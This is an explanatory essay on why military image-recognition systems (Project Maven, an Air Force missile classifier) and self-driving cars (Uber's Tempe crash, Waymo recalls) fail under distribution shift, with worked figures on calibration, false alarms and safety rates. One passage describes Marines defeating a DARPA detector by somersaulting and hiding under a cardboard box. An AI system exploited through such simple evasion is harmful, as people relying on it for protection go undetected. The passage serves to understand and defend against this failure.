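The project's leaders wanted a model in real use by the end of 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause little fuss. The special operators who received the software found it useless and disconnected it.

The detections flickered because the model treated each frame of video as a separate photograph. It could find a truck in one frame and lose it in the next. At 30 frames a second, a model that finds the truck in 80% of frames misses it in six frames every second. The software also marked far too many things.

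Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the settings. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. During a live raid, the model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. This won over some doubters, although more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

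An early press report, cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, was much more favourable. It put accuracy at about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building one week into combat trials. The two figures may come from different deployments, but both could also be true of the same one. Suppose there are 100 people and vehicles in view, and the model finds 80 of them but also mistakes 120 rocks, bushes and shadows for people or vehicles. Its recall, the share of the real people and vehicles it found, is 80%. But only 80 of its 200 detections are right, so its precision is 40% and more than half of its detections are wrong.

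Developers can trade precision against recall. If the software displays detections at a lower confidence, it finds more of the real objects but usually raises more false alarms. Detecting the person in the bushes is evidence of good recall, but the operators who stopped using the software were probably reacting to poor precision.

### From sand to jungle and snow

The models improved in desert conditions, and then the military tried them in the Philippines. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. *The world this wiki*, an online digest, gives their earlier accuracy in Afghanistan as 70%, though this second-hand figure deserves some caution.

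The new pictures showed different objects, against a mostly green background. A detector has to learn what to ignore as well as what to find. Training on desert footage penalises a model for confusing a vehicle with sand or rock, but not with a clump of trees, so how it handles trees is an accidental by-product of fitting the desert data. A model might also learn to look for a dark, sharp-edged patch on pale ground. This is a good sign of a vehicle in the desert, but under a forest canopy the ground is not pale and leaves break up the edges.

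In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow, another change of background. They also failed to recognise tanks, which their earlier training had not prepared them for. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%.

Maven's models also could not tell tanks that had lost their turrets from intact ones. This matters after a strike, when commanders want to know whether they have destroyed the target. More pictures of intact tanks in snow would not have solved this problem. If "tank" is the only label available, a model that applies it to a wreck has arguably made no mistake, but its answer is useless to a commander deciding whether to fire again. Someone first has to define intact and destroyed tanks as separate categories, then label examples of each.

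The Americans responded by collecting more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They sent these to the companies that supplied the models, among them Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes urgent calls for better algorithms and overnight retraining, after which the scores began to rise again.

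Retraining includes the new labelled pictures in the average penalty, so missing a tank in snow now increases that penalty. Retraining can build on the existing model because much of what it has learned about edges and shapes still applies. But 500 snow pictures added to 10,000 desert pictures would make up less than 5% of the average, so developers may need to give them extra weight.

The tanks in the column outside Kyiv stood in a line on a road, so a model trained mainly on such pictures could learn to rely on the line or the road. It is unknown whether this happened in Ukraine, but a rising score on more pictures of the same column could not have ruled it out.

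### Maven against human analysts

Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times, citing the same Pentagon data, adds that Maven's rate dropped below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

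These figures appear to be shares of objects identified correctly, which would leave out false alarms, the main complaint in Somalia. Military Times also gives no figure for analysts in bad weather. People see less through cloud too, so the gap in those conditions could be wider or narrower than the overall 24 points. Manson told The Wire China that the developers themselves found it hard to judge whether their algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for people.

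More recent statements are less precise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery side of Maven in January 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven. Manson's sources described many problems with recognising ships, where accuracy remains below what anyone would want. The Pentagon has also added large language models to Maven, but Manson told Bateman that they speed up the work around a target and do not find it in the images. Their broad training therefore does not directly improve recognition. Outside Maven, Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

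Maven's developers answered such comparisons by saying that their software could search vast areas that no human team could cover, and pass what it found to a person for checking. Human screening was also far from perfect. In one example that Bateman and Manson discuss, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

A rough calculation supports the reply. If analysts find 84% of the objects wherever they look but only have time to search a tenth of an area, they find 8.4% of the objects in it. Software that searches the whole area with a 60% detection rate finds far more. Even with a 30% detection rate, it finds more than the analysts do unless they can search over a third of the area.

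False alarms weaken the case for using image recognition to search large areas. *The world this wiki* reports that Maven still produced about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If that is roughly right, a search of 1,000 square kilometres yields 10,000 false detections. At 30 seconds each, one analyst would need about 83 hours to reject them all. The team could raise the threshold for showing a detection, but would then miss more real targets. Searching at scale therefore helps most where the software is fairly precise, and its precision can drop sharply on unfamiliar terrain.

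### The missile test

An operator could cope with a weak detector if its stated confidence fell along with its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported 2021 remarks by an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, about a test in which confidence did not fall with accuracy.

An experimental target-recognition program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who called the program "confidently wrong", said that it was right perhaps 25% of the time on the new data, while its stated confidence was 90%.

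The change of angle alone could greatly reduce accuracy. A missile on its launcher has a recognisable profile from the side, with a nose, a body and a vehicle underneath, but from above it is a narrow strip. A person who knows what a missile is can work out how it would look from above, but a classifier that has only met side views has no examples connecting the strip with the label. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The 25% figure was also a spoken estimate. Defense One describes a test, though Military Times later presented the figure as a result in real conditions.

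Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. This explains the errors fairly well, since pictures from above would probably have prevented many of them, but it explains the program's confidence less well. A program that lacks the right training data can still give a low confidence score, and this one did not, partly because of how classifiers calculate confidence.

### Why confidence stays high

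The missile program was badly calibrated. If it made 100 detections at 90% confidence, an operator would expect 10 to be wrong, but at the 25% accuracy Simpson reported, 75 would be. A rule that sends every detection below 80% confidence to a second analyst would catch none of these errors, because the program rated them all at 90%.

A typical classifier calculates a score for each label and then converts the scores into confidences. With two labels, "missile" with score a and "no missile" with score b, the conversion is

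confidence in "missile" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a is 2.2 higher than b, the result is 90%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles those used in training. The two confidences also have to add up to 100%, so the classifier can't indicate that it has little basis for either answer.

Confidence can even increase as the pictures become less like the training data. Suppose the difference between the scores is 2.2 times some feature of the image, such as how long and thin a bright patch is, and that this feature is about 1 for missiles in the training data. A picture from a new angle might have a value of 2, higher than anything in training, which makes the difference 4.4 and the confidence almost 99%. Training fitted the line to values around 1, but the line continues beyond them. Deep networks calculate their scores in a far more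 complicated way, but they can extrapolate the same way.

Developers often correct an overconfident network by dividing all its scores by a constant, known as the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the difference of 2.2 between the scores becomes 1.1, and the confidence drops from 90% to 75%. Developers choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on held-back examples, but these examples come from the training distribution, so the correction is only right for familiar conditions. In a classifier with two labels, it could not have brought the confidence down to 25%, because the preferred label always gets at least 50%.

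A calibration check on mixed data, like an average accuracy score, can hide failures on unfamiliar objects. Suppose a system makes 1,000 detections, each with a stated confidence of 90%. If 960 are of familiar kinds and 90% of those are right, 864 are correct. If only 25% of the other 40 are right, that adds 10. The overall accuracy is then 87.4%, close enough to 90% to look reassuring.

### Marines in a cardboard box

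In a test for Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Marines deliberately tried to fool a detector, whereas nobody had changed the jungle or the snow to fool Maven. Phil Root of DARPA recalls the test in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose also reported it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, for which Scharre gave an interview. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field trials in which drones, ground vehicles and sensors scouted for infantry squads, but it does not mention this test, so the story rests on Scharre's account.

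The detector was designed to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to get close enough to touch the robot without being detected. Eight Marines tried, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of himself as he advanced.

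Root pointed out that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Six eight-hour days of video of people walking, at 30 frames a second, would produce more than five million frames but little variety, because nearly all of them would show people upright.

The test was small. A detector that caught such approaches three times in ten would miss all eight Marines in about one of every 17 tests, if each attempt were independent. Some of the Marines moved in pairs, so there were fewer than eight separate attempts. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. The test does show how easily people can produce a distribution shift, since the Marines needed only a day and a box, and no knowledge of how the detector worked.

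A better detector might have correctly labelled the box, but a sentry would also have noticed that it was moving towards him and that giggling was coming from inside. To treat the box as a threat, a system has to infer why it is there, which requires the second and third levels of Endsley's model of situational awareness. Adding pictures of boxes and fir trees to the training data would deal with those two disguises, but other Marines could use a different one.

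### Collecting pictures before and during a war

Ukraine is good evidence that retraining can restore accuracy, at least when the terrain or equipment has changed. The computing can take as little as a night, but obtaining labelled pictures takes longer. When Maven started, the military had several years of drone video stored in cupboards, and the team could not use it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services did the first labelling, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms took over with varying success, and the NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

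*The world this wiki* puts the usual requirement at 10,000 accurately labelled images for one algorithm. At two minutes an image, that is about 333 hours of work, or one long day for a team of 30. An army can find 30 people, but it can't photograph the enemy's tanks in the snow until they are there. Russia invaded in February 2022. According to Kraus, Maven's "points of interest" were being passed frequently to the Ukrainians in May, after the Americans had resolved some early technical difficulties. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms adjusted to the terrain and the enemy's weapons are "mission-critical", particularly in the opening days. An army that relies on retraining is most likely to lack such algorithms then.

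One way to prepare image recognition for new terrain is to collect pictures in advance. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. At sea, however, a drop of spray on the lens of a drone boat with only one camera could interrupt the tracking. Even a large collection of ship images would not cover this problem unless it included pictures taken through wet lenses. Fitting each boat with several lenses might help more than improving the algorithm.

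Developers can also generate artificial pictures from real ones. This is useful because, according to Defense One, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get, while anyone can film pedestrians and streetlights from every side. A change of viewing angle is easy to foresee and simulate, so artificial views from above might well have helped the Air Force program, but behavior like the Marines' somersaulting is harder to foresee.

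Manson reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in active wars because he thought that only real use would improve them and teach a new generation of fighters to trust and handle them. The war in Ukraine supports his claim about improvement, since it supplied the pictures that were used to repair the models. In Somalia, however, operators who received an unready system switched it off, which counts against his claim about trust and handling, at least at first. The risk of using these systems also depends on what happens after a detection. An analyst who discards a false alarm loses a few seconds, but people can die if it leads to a strike.

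### Flagging unfamiliar pictures

Developers can also add a check that warns operators when a picture is unlike those the model was trained on. The check would work from the first day in new terrain, though it would not make the model more accurate there. The missile test showed that a model's confidence score is no use for detecting unfamiliar pictures, so the check has to measure unfamiliarity in some other way.

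One method compares each new picture with the training pictures. The developers record the average μ of some feature over the training data and its typical spread σ. For a new picture with the value x, they calculate

d = |x − μ| / σ

and flag the picture if d is large. Take the camera's angle below the horizon as the feature. If the training pictures have an average angle of 40° with a spread of 5°, a picture at 85° is nine spreads away, and a system that flags everything beyond three would reject it. Real systems apply the idea to hundreds of features that the network computes internally, and allow for the correlations between them. Another method is to train several networks from different random starting values and flag the pictures on which they disagree, though this fails if they have all learned the same shortcut.

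A much simpler check, requiring no machine learning, might have been enough for the missile program. The testers knew which sensor the data came from and its viewing angle. A rule that rejected data from any sensor or angle absent from the training set would have stopped the program before it produced its first wrong answer.

Snow and missing turrets don't show up in a camera's settings, so a system would have to detect them from the network's own features. But a network that learned to recognise tanks by their hulls and tracks may compute almost the same features for a wreck without a turret. The distance d would then be small, and the check would pass the wreck as a familiar tank. The Squad X detector poses another problem because it produced no detections of the Marines for a check to flag. The check would have to examine whole scenes, and it might miss one cardboard box in an otherwise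 ordinary field.

Flags also take up analysts' time. If the developers set the threshold so that 2% of familiar pictures exceed it, a drone fleet taking 50,000 pictures a day over familiar ground will generate 1,000 needless flags a day. A higher threshold reduces this number but lets more unfamiliar pictures through unflagged.

In the Philippines, where the whole background had changed, a check of this kind would probably have flagged nearly every picture. The unit itself would have had to go back to watching the video. But it would have known this on the first day instead of learning it from a run of bad detections, and it could have sent the flagged pictures straight to the people who label images for retraining.

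## Self-driving cars in situations they were not built for

A car travelling at 45 mph has to act within seconds, so it cannot set a doubtful picture aside as an analyst can. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had more than five seconds to act but still hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

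### How the car lost track of Elaine Herzberg

Uber's software gave each object it detected one of four labels: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using the object's earlier positions and a goal it assigned based on the label. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was.

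| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
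| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. It needed at least two positions and the time between them to calculate a speed, so with only one position it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would.

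Herzberg had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact. At an ordinary walking pace of 4.6 feet a second, she would cover about 18 feet in that time. The lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she would be about four feet into the car's lane when the car arrived. By this rough calculation, a program that ignored labels and extended the line of her last few positions could have predicted the collision while there was still time to stop.

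The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were not at a crossing. It could predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car covered about 61 feet in that second without alerting the operator. When the delay ended, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2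 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of road where the crash later happened. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

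The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. Signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, although a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path.

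Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, using a real car and a dummy with a bicycle, also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. Volvo's ordinary driver-assistance feature would probably have done better that night than Uber's far more ambitious system.

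The operator's behaviour fits a well-documented pattern called automation complacency. People supervise a machine less carefully the less often it fails, so making the machine more reliable can make its supervisor less attentive. Human supervision is an especially weak safeguard against brittleness because a brittle system can run for months without failing.

Uber changed the software after the crash. It now keeps an object's history when the label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and brakes without the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The engineers already knew about this case when they made the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle cases they had not seen.

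### The long tail

Engineers often attribute failures on the road to the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose that one such situation, perhaps a mattress sliding off a trailer, arises on average once per million miles. The chance of meeting it at least once in 100,000 test miles is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the testers will probably never see it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A fleet of that size would meet the sliding mattress about twice a week.

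If there are 1,000 different situations that each occur once every million miles on average, a car will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. In 100,000 miles of testing, it would have about 100 such encounters and leave about 905 of the situations unseen. To have a 95% chance of meeting a particular situation, the testers would need to drive about three million miles. They have no list of the 1,000 situations, so they can't count how many they have missed. A large fleet can drive three million miles in less than two weeks, but a fleet that size is already carrying passengers.

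The long tail of rare situations only partly explains the Tempe crash. Uber's test cars had driven that 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such crossings, but did not design the software to account for them.

The combination of a person on foot, a bicycle at her side, a dark road and no crosswalk may have been rare, though each of these is ordinary. Just ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and many of them will seldom or never come up in a test programme. More miles would have supplied more examples, but the software would still have discarded an object's history until somebody noticed that design fault and changed it.

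### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. They have "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and learner drivers have to know this rule.

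In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October, which it recorded as *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. According to the district's letter, which Government Technology quoted, the car then drove through a junction where every other vehicle had stopped.

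Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. This change sometimes led it to classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and to move the car on.

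The cars therefore had two rules, to stay stopped for a loading school bus and to keep out of a bus's way, and they followed the wrong one. A person can see that a driver who has extended the stop arm does not intend to move yet. The software had already recognised the bus, but it failed at choosing between two sound rules, which takes judgement.

The cause also shows that a distribution shift can arise inside a system. The feature for keeping out of the way predated the September release and had not caused this behaviour before. It began to fail when another part of the software started sending it different predictions, although the buses on the road were the same as in August. Each part might pass its own tests after such a change, so the developers have to test the parts together on situations the system handled correctly before.

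Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It traced 12 known citations and no known collisions to this behaviour. Some other incidents may have had a different cause. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, according to Blad, and the release can't have caused any before September because the cars did not have it yet.

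### The remote assistant's "No"

The violations continued after the update. The NTSB investigated one from the morning of 12 January 2026 and published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on a four-lane road in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

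Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. Meanwhile, the Waymo car had sent a question to the remote assistance staff who advise Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

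While it waited, the car did better than the people around it. It had stopped and detected that it might need help. The remote assistant, whose job was to supply the understanding that the software lacked, made the mistake. The preliminary findings don't explain why the assistant answered "No". The picture might have been poor, for example, or the assistant might have answered too quickly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known school bus violations had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency wants to find out whether the fix was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it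 had improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

The update may have helped even though most violations came after it. The first known case of the faulty behaviour was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and another 19 weeks passed before the end of March. At a constant weekly rate, about 70% of the violations would have come after the update, so a somewhat smaller majority would be consistent with a partial improvement. But a complete fix would have left almost none. Either the update missed some of the ways the original fault could arise, or the cars had other faults that led to the same violation. The wrong answer from Michigan shows that at least one violation had a different immediate cause.

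### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo also issued several recalls in 2026 for less common situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, the company reported that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane it couldn't safely cross and slow down but not stop. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

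Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June because they could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed this to the software wrongly putting the avoidance of other freeway hazards first "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In the first case, the car has noticed the closure but given it too little weight, whereas in the second it has not noticed the closure at all. A later version of the filing records that Waymo suspended freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

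Waymo had to stop freeway driving again in November. California barred it from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones, and the company then halted freeway driving throughout the country. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from these events. It is unclear whether the June update failed or the later cases had a new cause, but the nine days between the first updates and the return to freeways left little time for the cars to encounter unusual road works.

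A second recall filed the same day followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of him. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry assumes that he is still there and that his last signal still applies. If the car's software stopped applying the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software discarded data it had already gathered about Herzberg. But the brief public description doesn't rule out that the officer changed his signal while he was out of sight. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

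### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

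If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison is with a human driver approaching at the same speed as the car. It was school drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A cautious driver might already have slowed to 10 mph in case a child ran out, and would then have hit the girl at no more than 10 mph even without braking further.

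A car can react faster than any person and still fail to anticipate a child it cannot yet see, so NHTSA is examining how this car was meant to behave near schools as well as how fast it braked.

### Where each failure began

Endsley's three levels of situational awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) help to distinguish these cases, although there is often too little public evidence to say with confidence at which level a failure occurred.

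| Case | Level at which the system failed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Perception (wrong labels) and anticipation (wrong paths) | Whether the right label would have been enough |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Understanding: the car misread what the bus or another vehicle needed | Causes of violations outside the recall |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Possibly perception of the signals; the assistant then gave a wrong answer | Why the car was unsure and the assistant wrong |
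| Other school buses after the fix | Unknown | NHTSA is investigating |
| Flooded roads | Possibly none: the car detected the water but did not stop | Whether it understood the danger |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Perception, or the ranking of hazards | The filing allows either or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Unknown | Whether the cause was the same as in June |
| Hidden police officer | Possibly understanding: whether the instruction still applied | What the officer did while out of sight |
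| Child in Santa Monica | Possibly anticipation; detection was fast | Whether the approach speed was reasonable |

Only the Tempe crash clearly involved a failure of perception, and even there the sensors detected Herzberg in time. Better cameras or more labelled pictures therefore probably would not have prevented most of the failures whose causes are known. The flooded roads may not belong on Endsley's scale, since the car may have identified the danger and still made a bad choice.

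### Waymo's safety record

The same cars seem to crash much less often than human drivers. According to Waymo's own figures, reported by NPR, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates.

To calculate such figures, analysts divide the number of Waymo crashes of a certain severity by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. They estimate the human rate for the same areas from police crash records and traffic data. The reduction is then

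1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

The result depends on how closely the human and Waymo crash data match. City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so the human figures have to come from similar roads. People also often don't report minor collisions to the police, while federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so analysts adjust the human rate upwards for the less serious categories. Serious injuries rarely go unreported, so this adjustment affects the 91% figure less. The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for the effect on public safety if Waymo's cars replace typical drivers, but careful, sober drivers would have a lower crash rate.

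Serious crashes are also so rare that chance can affect the comparison. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo had three, a 90% reduction. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 71% to 98%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. Deaths are harder to compare, because Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death, and Waymo passed 100 million miles in total only in July 2025.

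Outside assessments have mostly supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. NPR cited two analyses that backed it, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's involvement means the study was not fully independent, but insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police records. Taken together, this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than typical drivers on the streets where they have operated. The evidence is weaker for freeways, heavy snow and new cities, where the cars have driven fewer miles.

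Human drivers also break the school bus rule, as the five in Austin did. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the filing gives no rates. Without them, it is unclear whether Waymo's cars were worse than average around buses. The best evidence against the cars is that a software release made them less reliable at following the law, which they were supposed to do consistently.

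### How a safer fleet can fail on easy cases

A driverless fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still have these failures. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in an unusual situation, such as a junction controlled by a police officer. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and has five crashes in ordinary traffic and four in unusual situations. Its total of nine is 91% lower than the human total, although it is four times as likely as a person to crash in the unusual situations. Most human crashes come from speeding, drinking or not paying attention, and a machine can avoid nearly all of these even if it can't interpret a police officer's gestures as well as a learner driver can.

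Many of the failures don't enter crash statistics. Illegally passing a stopped school bus counts only if the car hits somebody, and a child is in front of the bus for just a few seconds at each stop. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 32 of these violations by late January 2026. If one illegal pass in 10,000 led to a collision, there would be a more than 99% chance of no collision in 32 passes. A clean crash record after so few violations is therefore weak evidence that the passes were safe. To learn how the cars behave around buses, regulators have to count violations and divide them by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

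Cars running the same software also share its errors. A person who misunderstands the rule about school buses doesn't pass the mistake on to other drivers, but the September release gave the same fault to thousands of cars within a short time. The fleet's past safety record then described software that the cars were no longer running. Repairs also reach every car, and Waymo installed its November update across the fleet in under two weeks. No campaign could correct thousands of human drivers that fast, although a quick repair can still be incomplete, as it was in Austin.

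A driving test works for people partly because a person who has some of the abilities needed for driving usually has the others. An examiner who sees a learner handle traffic lights, pedestrians and parked cars can reasonably assume that she would also stay behind a school bus until the children have crossed. The Waymo cases show that this assumption is unsafe for software. A car can excel at what an examiner would normally check and still drive into a closed lane, so regulators need to test such situations directly.

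### Asking a person for help

Remote assistance is an attractive remedy because one person can help many cars, stepping in only when needed. After the collision in Santa Monica, for example, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Neither task required a fast reaction, and a person could easily work out what to do.

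Remote help is useful only if the car can wait safely for an answer. A remote assistant could not have saved Herzberg after the car recognised the emergency, because only 1.2 seconds were left. Remote help suits slow streets much better than freeways, where a car that stops in its lane to get help with some traffic cones creates a new danger.

The car also has to detect that it needs help, and it will not request any if its software is wrong with high confidence, as the Air Force's missile detector was. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's software determined that the car was in the way and moved it on, and nothing in the recall filing suggests that it requested help first. A lower threshold for requesting help would catch more such mistakes, but it would also send the assistants more questions with obvious answers, which can make people complacent.

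Even a good assistant will sometimes be wrong, so it matters what the car does with the answer. Suppose that a car puts the chance that a bus is loading at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and that its assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" divides the odds by 49:

4 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.08

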